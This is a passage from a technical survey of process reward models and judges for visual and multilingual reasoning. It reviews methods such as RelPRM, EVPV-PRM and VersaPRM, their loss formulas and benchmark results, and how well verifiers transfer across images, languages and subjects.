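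The next term applies when an edit makes a statement true or false. With z₊ for the image where it is true and z₋ for the image where it is false, the loss is

$$L_{\text{change}} = \max\big(0,\;1-(z_+-z_-)\big)$$

If "E is to the left of R" scores 0.8 for an image where it is true and 0.7 for one where it is false, the logits are 1.39 and 0.85, and the loss is 0.46. The loss reaches zero once the score for the false case falls to about 0.6. A score of 0.6 still means "probably correct", so training also needs the ordinary label loss to push it below 0.5.

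The last two terms concern how much the logit changes between the original and the edited image, written Δz. If the edit is irrelevant to the step, the score should stay the same. If the edit matters, two wordings t₁ and t₂ of the same claim should respond to it equally:

$$L_{\text{irrelevant}}=\mathrm{SmoothL1}(\Delta z),\qquad L_{\text{wording}}=\mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\Delta z(t_1)-\Delta z(t_2)\big)$$

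SmoothL1 is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. The total loss is the label loss plus all of these terms, weighted 0.1 for the first two and 0.05 for the last two. The added terms are used only in training. Afterwards, RelPRM scores a step in one pass from the original image, like VisualPRM.

### What RelPRM gained, and the limits of synthetic scenes

On the paired test, RelPRM ranked 82 relation pairs and 97 calculation pairs correctly, so the gap fell from 31 to 15 points. The gain of 18 relation pairs is about three standard errors even if the two verifiers' results are treated as independent. In the triangle problem, "adjacent" now scores 0.943 and "opposite" 0.426.

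The next table shows how much each part of the method contributes. RelProcessBench consists of new scenes from the same pipeline. Its score is balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

| Verifier | VisualProcessBench | RelProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Trained on program-checked labels only | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| RelPRM without evidence views | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| RelPRM without the edited-image and wording losses | 65.1 | 66.7 |
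| RelPRM | 66.2 | 68.4 |

The new labels alone account for about two-thirds of the gain on synthetic scenes but less than a third of the gain on VisualProcessBench. Accurate labels for synthetic scenes seem to teach the verifier a good deal about such scenes, and the other losses seem to help it apply that skill to other images.

InternVL2.5-8B, a general model the same size as VisualPRM, scored slightly higher on RelProcessBench (59.7) without any training as a verifier. But VisualPRM leads by 14 points on VisualProcessBench. Its training on 2 million Monte Carlo labels evidently improved its checking of ordinary solution steps but not of relations.

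The synthetic scenes are limited to simple shapes, arrows and charts, and the sentences follow a fixed grammar that, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't cover all the ways people phrase a claim. RelPRM's score falls from 70.9 on new scenes to 64.2 when the wording is also new. Textbook diagrams also use conventions that such scenes may lack, such as small marks that show which sides are equal. A score of 68.4 is low for a verifier trained on more than a million exact labels from the same pipeline. The backbone may not detect small differences in position well enough, which would limit the benefit of better labels.

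It is also uncertain how much RelPRM helps in choosing solutions. With InternVL2.5-8B, its picks from eight candidates averaged 42.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for VisualPRM and 40.5% for majority voting. Gui and colleagues say that all the methods had the same candidates. But VisualPRM's average matches the one in its original paper, while majority voting's is 1.7 points higher than it was there. If VisualPRM's scores come from the original candidates and RelPRM's from better ones, that difference could explain RelPRM's whole lead over VisualPRM.

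### Comparing claims with a list of visual facts

EVPV-PRM, the verifier in *Grounding the Score*, checks perception in a separate stage. For each step, the generator must write the visual claim behind it, such as "the hypotenuse is 20", or mark the step as not depending on the image. A second model, the extractor, reads the image and question and independently lists numbers, relations and parts. A matching rule then checks each claim against this list and gives it a support score between 0 and 1.

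With M claims and support scores p_j, the solution's visual reliability r is essentially their geometric mean. A gate g then scales the reward of every step that depends on the image:

$$r=\exp\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon+p_j)\Big),\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(r-0.5)}},\qquad R_t=g\,R_t^{\text{base}}$$

The base reward runs from −1 for a step that is certainly wrong to 1 for one that is certainly correct, and ε is one millionth. Suppose a solution to the triangle problem wrongly gives the hypotenuse as 30 but gives the correct angle. The extractor lists 20 and 60°, so the hypotenuse claim has a support score of 0 and the angle claim has a score of, say, 0.95. Reliability falls to about 0.001 and the gate to 0.007. A base reward of 0.8 then becomes 0.005, which is neutral.

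The gate can't turn an accepted step into a rejected one, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. If the verifier had correctly rejected the misread step with a reward of −0.8, the gate would have made that reward neutral too, raising the bad solution's overall score.

The matching rule also has gaps. It accepts numbers within 15% of the extracted value, so a step that reads 20 as 22 passes. It compares which objects a relation involves but not their order, so "AB is longer than CD" would match the fact "CD is longer than AB". The list of relation types doesn't include a side being opposite an angle, so the mistake in the triangle problem would probably count as an unclassifiable claim, with a neutral support score of 0.5. If the two numerical claims had good support, the gate would keep about 94% of the reward.

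Even so, EVPV-PRM scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench, higher than RelPRM, though RelPRM's published comparison omits EVPV-PRM. The gate can't explain the higher score, because the benchmark uses only whether a step's reward is above or below zero. The improvement seems to come from using the extracted facts as evidence when judging each step. The table shows the results of changing that evidence.

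| Evidence available | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
| Image and a caption | 63.4 |
| Image without facts | 62.1 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.8 |
| Facts without image | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

Without the facts, the verifier matches VisualPRM. Without the image or the facts, it does no better than chance. The second result is the closest available to a text-only verifier's score on VisualProcessBench, but it isn't a fair estimate because this model was trained with images and then tested without them. A verifier trained on text would have learned to judge steps without images.

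The facts also helped general models used as judges. Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 6.9 points, from 58.5 to 65.5, and Gemini-2.5-Pro by 1.5. The first result is surprising because Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the lists used to train the extractor. It had the correct solutions while writing them, which showed which details mattered. When judging an unfamiliar solution, it apparently misses details that it can read when directed to them.

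Human annotators checked the extracted facts for 534 problems. They found that 82% were accurate and that the lists included 92% of the facts needed for a solution. Relations were wrong most often, at 26%. The generators' lists of claims were fairly complete, though InternVL2.5-8B did not declare a visual claim in 11% of the steps that needed one, compared with only 1% for the 38-billion-parameter version.

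In best-of-8 selection on six benchmarks, EVPV-PRM beat VisualPRM by 1.3, 1.0 and 4.2 points for generators with 8, 26 and 38 billion parameters, based on averages calculated from the individual benchmark scores. With the smallest generator, EVPV-PRM scored 6 points lower on MathVerse and 8 points higher on MathVista. VisualPRM's scores again match those in its original paper, and EVPV-PRM's candidates came from a prompt that asks for visual claims, so differences between the candidates may explain part of these gaps.

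### Asking a tool about the image

The extractor reads an image once, before it has seen any solution. *TIM-PRM* (2025) instead trains a verifier that can query an outside model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, about the image as it checks each step. For the triangle, the query could be which side is next to the marked angle, with no mention that the solution calls y the opposite side. Leaving out the solution's claim should reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to see in an image whatever the solution has just described.

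TIM-PRM scored 61.7 on VisualProcessBench with 8 billion parameters and 60.3 with 2 billion, which is only about the same as VisualPRM. The model that answers the questions scored 58.2 when it judged the steps by itself, so the combination does better than that model alone. But both TIM-PRM verifiers start from Qwen3-VL, a newer model family than VisualPRM's, and the better base model probably accounts for some of their performance.

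The questions also take time. *Grounding the Score* reports about one tool call for every five steps. Solutions in VisualProcessBench average 9.4 steps, so checking eight candidates would take about 16 calls, whereas the extractor runs once for all eight. But a question can target the exact detail a step depends on, which a list made in advance may omit.

The paired test would show how well a verifier checks relations, which scores on VisualProcessBench don't. Running it on EVPV-PRM, TIM-PRM and VRPRM would require scoring only 400 steps with each.

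### Training the generator to see more accurately

The methods so far train a verifier and leave the generator unchanged. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, train both. Their verifier, Perceval, compares each claim a response makes about the image with the image itself and returns the exact phrases that are wrong, instead of scoring steps. Gemini-2.5-Pro provided the training examples by checking responses from smaller models.

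Perceval then guides the generator's training with GRPO. Normally every token in a response has the same advantage A, which is positive if the response did better than others to the same problem. The group lowers it for tokens in phrases that Perceval has flagged:

$$A'_t=A-\alpha\,m_t\,|A|$$

Here m_t is 1 for a flagged token and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.1. A flagged token's advantage falls from 1 to 0.9 in a good response and from −1 to −1.1 in a bad one. Training therefore still reinforces a misreading that happens to lead to the right answer, but slightly less than it would without the penalty. With a stronger penalty (α = 0.3), a 3-billion-parameter generator did worse than with ordinary GRPO on three of four benchmarks. Min and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty also falls on harmless words inside the flagged phrases.

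Training with Perceval raised accuracy on V*, the test of fine visual detail, from 80.1% under ordinary GRPO to 83.3% with the 3-billion-parameter generator, and from 84.3% to 86.4% with the 7-billion-parameter one. V* has 191 images, so the gains amount to six and four images. Accuracy on MathVision rose by 3 points with both generators, although the group used Perceval only on perception problems during training. The MathVision scores are consistent with a subset of 304 problems, which would make each gain nine problems. Accuracy on MathVista hardly changed. This resembles the result of the blindfolded-reasoner test, where rewarding accurate visual facts also helped perception more than mathematics.

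Perceval can also correct solutions after training. When it flags a phrase, the system deletes everything from that point on, and the generator continues from the remaining text. With up to 16 rounds, this reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for majority voting over 16 answers. The comparison doesn't include the compute used to run Perceval in every round. The method suits perception errors because it removes a misreading before later steps can build on it, but Perceval doesn't check for errors in the reasoning itself.

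Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, train only the generator. A language model compares each new response with a reference response, using a description of the image written by Gemini. If it finds the new one more faithful to the image, the visual score S_vis is 1, and otherwise it is 0. This score multiplies the rest of the reward:

$$R=S_{\text{vis}}\,(0.9\,S_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,S_{\text{format}})$$

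A well-formatted response with the right answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the visual comparison and 0 if it fails. A response that passes but gives a wrong answer still gets 0.1. A response must therefore pass the visual comparison to get any reward, which is a much stricter rule than Perceval's 10% adjustment. The rule is also cruder, because it applies to the whole response and doesn't locate the misreading. In a check on 100 responses to geometry problems, the best judge agreed with people more than 88% of the time.

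With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PaLMR beat ordinary GRPO by 4.2 points on HallusionBench, a test of false claims about images, and by 1.6 on the MathVerse problems whose information is all in the image. On MathVista it was 0.3 points behind. The advantage disappeared with the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 75.2% on HallusionBench with PaLMR and 75.3% with GRPO. Li, Yan and colleagues attribute this to the references, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the new model's responses nearly always beat these references, S_vis is nearly always 1 and the reward is the same as in GRPO. The references would have to improve along with the generator.

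An approach that takes less compute is to compare steps with a stored solution. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, keep the steps that VisualPRM's dataset labels correct and reward the generator when its intermediate results match them in order. This needs no verifier during training, but the comparison doesn't use the image. If a misreading passed the Monte Carlo check and led to a wrong intermediate result, the generator could earn credit for repeating that result. A correct solution that takes a different route may get only partial credit.

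### Crops, marks and sketches

Some newer models crop an image to enlarge a detail, mark objects in it or draw on it, then continue reasoning from the edited image. These edits create errors that a verifier can't find in the text. Suppose a model crops the triangle so tightly that it cuts off the 60° mark, then writes that no angle is marked. That statement is true of the cropped image, so the verifier would have to check the crop to find the mistake.

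*What, Whether and How?* (2026) tests whether general vision-language models can guide this kind of reasoning. Gemma3-27B, Ovis2-34B and InternVL2.5-78B each score eight possible next steps, which may include images as well as text, and the search continues from the highest-scoring one.

*Discriminative Visual Process Rewards for Scaling Thinking at Test-Time with Images* trains a verifier, DiscPRM, to score crops, annotations and sketches along with the written steps, and to check whether the text agrees with the images. Its training set, VTReward-100K, contains labelled sequences of these steps, and a companion benchmark, VABench, tests whether verifiers can find errors in such sequences. Using DiscPRM for best-of-N selection improved accuracy by more than 5% across benchmarks. As with VisualPRM, majority voting alone might have produced much of that gain.

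*SketchVL* (2026) uses a similar check to train a model that draws on charts. Its verifier, FinePRM, receives the image before and after each drawing action and a statement of the action's purpose. It puts the result in one of four categories, worth 1 to 4 points, and training uses these points to set how much credit each action gets. A drawn mark may be easier to check than a sentence about a diagram, because the statement gives the model's intention and the two images show exactly what the model changed.

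## Problems that combine an image with a language other than English

The tests described so far change either the language or the type of problem. MCLM has no images, and the benchmarks used for VisualPRM are mostly in English. A Swahili geometry problem with a diagram presents both difficulties. Two studies from 2026 come close to this setting. One tests judges that compare whole answers, and the other uses a step verifier to choose answers to exam questions.

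### A judge benchmark in 25 languages

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-JudgeBench, built by translating two English datasets into 24 other languages. The benchmark tests preferences between whole answers, not the checking of steps. One dataset is VL-RewardBench, with about 1,240 pairs per language. The other, OpenCQA, contains questions about charts and came without preference labels, so GPT-5's choices serve as the answer key. In a sample of 300, at least two of three human annotators agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time.

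Gemini-3-Pro translated each question and its two responses into all 24 languages in a single prompt. A person checked translations that scored below 0.75 on automatic quality measures by translating them back into English. The researchers retranslated the bad ones and dropped those that still scored too low. In a final check of about 200 back-translated examples, a reviewer found serious errors in 0.5%. Back-translation can hide mistakes, because the model may restore the intended meaning when it translates back into English. A native speaker also checked 300 Bengali examples and found no serious errors, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on back-translation.

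Translation quality has a large effect on the scores. With two weaker translators, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge, fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and 58.1%. Laskar and colleagues argue that the differences between languages are real because the judges' ranking stayed the same with every translator, but a poor Kazakh translation could lower every judge's Kazakh score without changing the ranking. However, GPT-5 scored 80.6% in Kazakh and 81.7% in English, so most Kazakh translations must have kept the differences that matter for judging.

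### Which judges lose accuracy outside English

The group tested seven proprietary judges and 15 open ones with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of some of them on VL-RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | English | Average of other 24 languages | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 71.2 | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
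| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 58.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 40.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 40.2 | 40.8 | 37.9 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B lose less than one point on average outside English. Laskar and colleagues write that some cheaper models collapse in other languages despite strong English performance, but their table doesn't support this. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is just as weak in English, and Claude-4.5-Haiku scores slightly lower in English than in the other languages.

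Model size doesn't predict the loss well. Among the InternVL-3.5 models, the average loss is 4.1 points with 2 billion parameters, 0.9 with 8 billion and 3.3 with 14 billion. Larger Qwen3-VL models are generally more accurate, but the 32-billion-parameter version loses more in Kazakh than the 8-billion one.

Language resources predict performance somewhat better. Qwen3-VL-32B averages 69.5% in the 15 languages the paper classes as high-resource, 68.5% in the nine medium-resource ones and 62.0% in Kazakh, the only low-resource language. GPT-5 averages 81.5%, 81.2% and 80.6%, respectively. With only one low-resource language, we can't tell whether the lower scores are due to scarce training data or something particular to Kazakh.

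Judges also became less consistent outside English. Laskar and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and measured how much accuracy changed. The average change rose from 11.0 to 14.4 points for the Qwen3-VL family, from 15.8 to 31.2 for InternVL-3.5 and from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma-3. Order can't bias a step verifier that scores one solution at a time, so part of the judges' difficulty may not carry over to such verifiers. The group also reports how much each judge's accuracy varies between languages, but low variation isn't always good, because a judge that guesses will be about equally accurate in every language.

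To see whether training helps, the group fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a third translated dataset of more than 100,000 preferences. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 14 points higher than the untuned model's when the untuned model gave only a verdict, and 10 points higher when it also gave reasons. The fine-tuned judge would therefore score about 72%, higher than the untuned 32-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't break down this judge's results by language or compare it with a judge fine-tuned only on English, so the gain may come from learning the task rather than from the other languages.

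### A step verifier on exam questions in 11 languages

Baxevanakis and Yang (2026), in *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, tested a step verifier on EXAMS-V, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from school exams in about 20 subjects. Each question is a single image that contains the question text, the answer options and any diagram. The validation set has 4,651 questions in Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, Croatian, English, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Polish and Serbian.

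Baxevanakis and Yang had two small generators each write eight solutions per question, then compared majority voting with two other ways to choose an answer. One used the 7-billion-parameter verifier from Ong and colleagues. In the other, called a generative critic, the generator rated its own solutions for relevance, agreement with the image and logic. Either method could overrule the vote only when no answer had more than four of the eight votes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

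| Generator | Majority vote | Step verifier | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.60 | 66.05 | 65.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.49 | 81.40 | 81.01 |

The step verifier didn't clearly beat voting. With the older generator it got 21 more questions right than voting, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18), and with the newer one it got four fewer. It scored each solution as a single step, so it wasn't checking individual steps. In a trial on 200 questions, scoring each step separately gave 63.0% accuracy, the same as voting, while scoring whole solutions gave 66.0%. The margin of error was about 7 points.

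Guided search did no better than voting. The generator first described the image, then reasoned from the description alone, while the verifier scored each step with access to the image. With Qwen3.5-4B, guided search took almost nine times as much computation as voting and reached 80.74% accuracy, compared with 81.13% for voting on the same questions. The verifier gave reasoning steps an average score of 0.85, so its scores did little to distinguish one continuation from another. On 72% of the questions, all the surviving solutions gave the same answer.

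There is no sign that the languages made the verifier less effective. It was also hardly better than voting on Ong and colleagues' own benchmarks, which are mostly in English. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it beat voting by 0.5 points on those benchmarks and by 0.45 on the multilingual test, though the two tests differ in subject and format.

Baxevanakis and Yang give results by language only for the generators and majority voting. These results are hard to compare across languages because each language has its own exam questions. With Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy is 93.5% in Bulgarian, 73.5% in English and 57.0% in Polish. Accuracy in English was low partly because many solutions reached the token limit before giving an answer. Doubling the limit raised accuracy by 17.3 points in English, compared with 1.5 in Bulgarian.

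### Foreign text inside the image or beside it

MM-JudgeBench leaves the image unchanged, so a judge model may get a French question about a chart with English labels. In EXAMS-V, by contrast, the foreign text is inside the image, and a model has to read it before it can start on the problem. A verifier that handles Arabic text well could still fail if it can't recognize Arabic letters in a picture.

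In *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two with 128 questions about charts and tables, which they redrew with labels in 24 languages. They tested models that answer questions, not verifiers. In one condition, the question stayed in English while the language of the labels changed. In another, the labels, question and answer were all in the same language. The table shows four models' accuracy in percent, with the last column calculated from the results for each language.

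| Model | All in English | English question, other labels | All in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 86.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 82.8 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 79.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

Changing the language of the labels alone accounts for most or all of the loss. All 25 models in the study did worse when the labels weren't in English, and the largest drop was 17.8 points, for Chart-R1, a model specialized in charts. Changing the language of the question as well lowered Gemini-3.8-Flash's score by another point and made little difference to GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Luna did slightly better when the question was in the same language as the labels.

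With 128 questions, a difference of a point or two between conditions is weak evidence of a real effect. The redrawn charts may also contain errors. Automatic checks flagged 82% of the question versions, and human reviewers eventually accepted all of them, but the group did not count the corrections.

Results on the chart half of MM-JudgeBench hint that judges may also be affected when the question and the chart's labels are in different languages. Outside English, the seven open judges that scored above 60% on charts dropped by an average of 2.8 points on charts and 1.5 on VL-RewardBench. The drop might be larger on charts because their labels are in English and match only the English questions. But the two parts also differ in task and in how the correct choices were determined.

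In mathematics, the distinction matters most for charts and word problems printed as images. It matters less for a triangle marked with 20, 60° and y, which looks the same in Swahili and English textbooks.

### Whether the losses add up

Suppose a verifier is tested on the same steps in four conditions: in English or Swahili, with the necessary facts given in text or only in a diagram. If A is its accuracy in each condition, the interaction is

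$$I=A_{\text{Swahili, text}}+A_{\text{English, diagram}}-A_{\text{English, text}}-A_{\text{Swahili, diagram}}$$

The combined loss equals the sum of the two separate losses if I is zero, is larger if I is positive (the losses compound), and is smaller if I is negative (they overlap).

The difficulties of language and image could plausibly overlap or compound. In the triangle problem from earlier sections, the question is only "Find y", so there is little Swahili to misread. But to catch a step that wrongly calls y the opposite side, the verifier must both understand the Swahili word for "opposite" and check it against the diagram.

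The comparison is harder to interpret when accuracy is close to guessing. Suppose a verifier ranks 95% of pairs correctly when the facts are in text and 64% when they are in a diagram. Guessing gives 50%, so the verifier is 45 points above guessing on text and 14 on diagrams. If switching to Swahili removes a fifth of each advantage, accuracy falls to 86% on text and about 61% on diagrams. Swahili then lowers accuracy by 9 points on text but only 3 on diagrams, so the combined loss from Swahili and diagrams is smaller than the sum of their separate losses. This happens because the verifier had less accuracy to lose on diagrams, so a small language gap in a weak visual verifier isn't evidence that it handles the language well.

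Neither 2026 study can settle the question, because MM-JudgeBench has no version of its pairs with the image's content written out as text, and EXAMS-V has neither a text version nor the same questions in every language. *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024) treated language and image as separate difficulties. It tried translating the text into English, which helped only sometimes, and replacing the image with a caption. It studied models that answer questions, so it didn't measure the effect on a verifier.

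### A step judge for Chinese problems with images

K12-PEM comes closest to a step verifier for problems that combine an image with a language other than English. In *K12Vista*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 840,000 solutions to Chinese school problems with images, in mathematics and four other subjects. Four larger models voted on whether each step was correct and, if not, what kind of error it contained. People labelled the 3,033 solutions in the test set. The table shows the percentage of steps that each judge labelled correctly.

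| Judge | All steps | Correct steps | Image errors | Calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K12-PEM | 69.4 | 94.3 | 53.6 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 89.2 | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 48.7 | 81.9 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

Training clearly helped, and K12-PEM identified image errors slightly more often than calculation errors. However, it also receives a reference solution. If the reference lists y as adjacent to the angle, K12-PEM can reject "opposite" without using the diagram. Because it needs a reference, it also can't be used as is to choose among solutions to a new problem. The test may also be too easy, because its questions come from the same collection as the training data, and every question in that collection appears in training at least three times.

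K12-PEM doesn't show how the two losses interact either, because it has no English version and Qwen models are already strong in Chinese. No published step verifier seems to have been trained or tested on image problems in a language like Swahili. Work on multilingual visual reasoning has mostly concerned the generator. *LaV-CoT* (2025), for example, covers 13 languages, but its rewards check features such as the language tag and the number of objects, not whether each step is correct. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) names the lack of good training and test data as the main obstacle.

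Existing data could give a first indication. Ai and colleagues published human labels for about 50,000 steps, from problems with and without images. Some of the problems come from OlympiadBench, which is in English and Chinese. The paper reports judges' accuracy by type of input but not by language. If the selection includes enough Chinese problems, researchers could split the results by both input type and language without new labels, though the groups would differ in difficulty.

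### The smallest useful experiment

A cleaner test could use the program-checked statements from Gui and colleagues' RelProcess, because the facts of each scene are available as both text and an image. The statements also follow a fixed grammar, so a native speaker could translate the sentence patterns once instead of checking thousands of separate translations.

Researchers would take pairs of true and false statements, put each pair in English and Swahili, and have VisualPRM score it once with the text description and once with the image. They would then measure the share of pairs ranked correctly in each condition. With 100 pairs and accuracies like those in the example above, the interaction between language and input type would have a standard error of about 8 points if the four results were independent. About 1,000 pairs would reduce it to 2.5 points, which would require 8,000 scores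 for English and Swahili but no new human step labels. German would be a useful third language, because English-trained verifiers performed nearly as well on text problems in German as in English.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Asking VisualPRM's backbone to translate some of the Swahili statements would show whether it understands them. Training a second verifier on Swahili statements from the same program would then give the transfer gap. Simple scenes aren't mathematics problems, so a sensible follow-up would use the 100 questions in Gui and colleagues' paired test, translated and checked by hand.

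## Language, image and subject gaps compared

Researchers can also apply a mathematics verifier to a new subject, such as law or biology, while keeping all the material in English text. They have tested this kind of transfer much more directly than transfer to diagrams, so the results help show whether the language and image losses are specific to those changes or also occur when only the subject changes.

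### Mathematics verifiers on fourteen subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics verifiers on about 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions per question. They used weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer. A solution's score was its lowest step score. The table shows the gain over ordinary majority voting, in percentage points.

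| Subjects | Math-Shepherd verifier | PRM800K verifier (Qwen) | PRM800K verifier (Llama) | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Physics, chemistry, engineering, computer science | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Nine other subjects | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Law (one of the nine) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

The first three verifiers were trained only on mathematics, and outside the sciences they were hardly better than voting. VersaPRM is the Llama verifier from the fourth column, trained further on 84,000 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions from all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given the correct answers and labelled the steps of these solutions. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand and estimate that about 75% of the solutions have correct labels.

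VersaPRM and the verifier it started from scored the same solutions, so the difference between them is close to a transfer gap. VersaPRM leads by 3.5 points in mathematics, 3.0 in the four related subjects and 2.5 in the other nine. By this measure, the mathematics verifier's gap is no larger in distant subjects than in mathematics. Much of VersaPRM's improvement probably came from learning what MMLU-Pro questions and Llama's solutions look like. Variety also helped, since training on a random mix of subjects worked better than training on the same amount of MMLU-Pro mathematics, even for mathematics questions. The gap is larger in law, at 7.0 points, but that is only about 10 of 145 questions.

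Weighted voting makes all these gaps look small, because even when a verifier's scores are meaningless, it gives roughly the same answers as majority voting. Best-of-N with meaningless scores is equivalent to picking an answer at random. With best-of-N, the mathematics verifiers failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics, while VersaPRM beat it in all three groups of subjects.

The choice of backbone also affected results. When Zeng and colleagues gave the same multi-subject training to a verifier built on Qwen2.5-Math, it did worse than VersaPRM. They attribute this to the Qwen backbone's limited general knowledge. Starting from plain Llama instead of the Llama mathematics verifier lowered results in mathematics but made little difference in other subjects, so earlier training in checking mathematics added little there once the verifier was trained on labels for those subjects.

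### Finding errors in science and logic

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers find the first wrong step in a solution, which voting results do not show. It contains 3,595 solutions by 15 models. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro and the logic questions from five datasets, each covering a different kind of reasoning. Three people annotated each solution, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators could not reach a majority. The benchmark uses the same F1 score as ProcessBench.

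| Judge | ProcessBench | Biology | Physics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic (average of five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 22.9 | 34.6 | 32.5 | 20.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 33.6 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 33.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 24.4 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 28.8 | 26.7 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 44.3 | 31.0 | 22.4 | 23.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 59.3 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 35.7 | 36.2 |
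| Gemini-3.8-Flash, prompted | 83.4 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 64.0 |

The first judge in the table, the 7-billion-parameter verifier from Zhang and colleagues, scores 47 points lower on average across the nine parts of LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench. The 11 general models that Sun and colleagues tested also score 20 to 30 points lower, even though they weren't specialized in checking mathematics. At least 20 of the 47 points are therefore probably due to LSR-Ben being a harder test.

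LSR-Ben is harder than ProcessBench partly because its solutions are longer, averaging 13.7 steps compared with 7.1. A verifier that judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, would pass about 70% of correct 7-step solutions but only about 49% of correct 14-step ones.

The mathematics verifiers mostly fail by accepting errors. In biology, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes 90.4% of correct solutions but finds the first error in only 13.1% of flawed ones. Part of the problem may be the threshold. Sun and colleagues tuned it for VersaPRM and Universal-PRM, using 40 solutions from each part of the benchmark, but not for the Qwen verifiers. This may account for some of VersaPRM's lead over the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier. VersaPRM may also have been trained on some of the science questions.

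In biology, VersaPRM performs far better than the two 7-billion-parameter mathematics verifiers, but it does worse than both in physics and chemistry. Annotators classed 43.5% of the first errors in biology as wrong background knowledge, while the largest group in chemistry was miscalculation, at 46.5%.

Sun and colleagues also broke down the results by error type for the four best verifiers and the four best general models. The table shows how often each group located the first error exactly, calculated from the published rates of missed errors and premature alarms.

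| Type of error | Verifiers (%) | General models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong background knowledge | 18.7 | 47.3 |
| Contradicts the question | 27.1 | 54.1 |
| Miscalculation | 23.0 | 35.8 |
| Faulty logic | 25.7 | 44.9 |

The verifiers trail by 29 points on knowledge errors and 13 on miscalculations, which fits the idea that they lack facts. But missing facts can't explain why they also locate fewer than a quarter of the miscalculations, the kind of error they should be best at finding. Perhaps unfamiliar wording makes the errors harder for them to detect, or the fact that most steps in some solutions aren't calculations.

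### Noisy labels and step-by-step scoring

Labels for law or medicine are harder to get right than labels for arithmetic, and bad labels could make a subject look harder to transfer to than it is. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained step and outcome verifiers from the same backbones. With human labels from PRM800K, the step verifier chose better mathematics solutions than the outcome verifier. With Zeng and colleagues' labels for 14 subjects, it was only about as good. Step verifiers also had almost no advantage in most of the multilingual tests by Wang and colleagues, who used machine-translated labels.

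Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is label noise, since the step verifier got much worse when they flipped some of the PRM800K labels at random. The second is solution length, since a longer solution gives a step verifier more chances to reject a correct step. The evidence for length is weaker. Although the step verifier got worse at judging longer solutions, its gain over voting was almost unrelated to a subject's average solution length (correlation −0.06).

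In tests across subjects, the best choice was an outcome verifier that writes a critique of the whole solution before giving its verdict. It took over 100 times as long per solution as the verifiers that output only a score.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports a similar result for error detection. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on Zeng and colleagues' step labels reached an F1 of 49.5 on held-out solutions from the same subjects, compared with 46.0 for a version trained only on outcomes. The step-trained verifier found 77% of the first errors but passed only 36% of the correct solutions. Since the test labels are also machine-made, some of the verifier's apparent mistakes may be correct judgements.

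### Exact labels from planning problems

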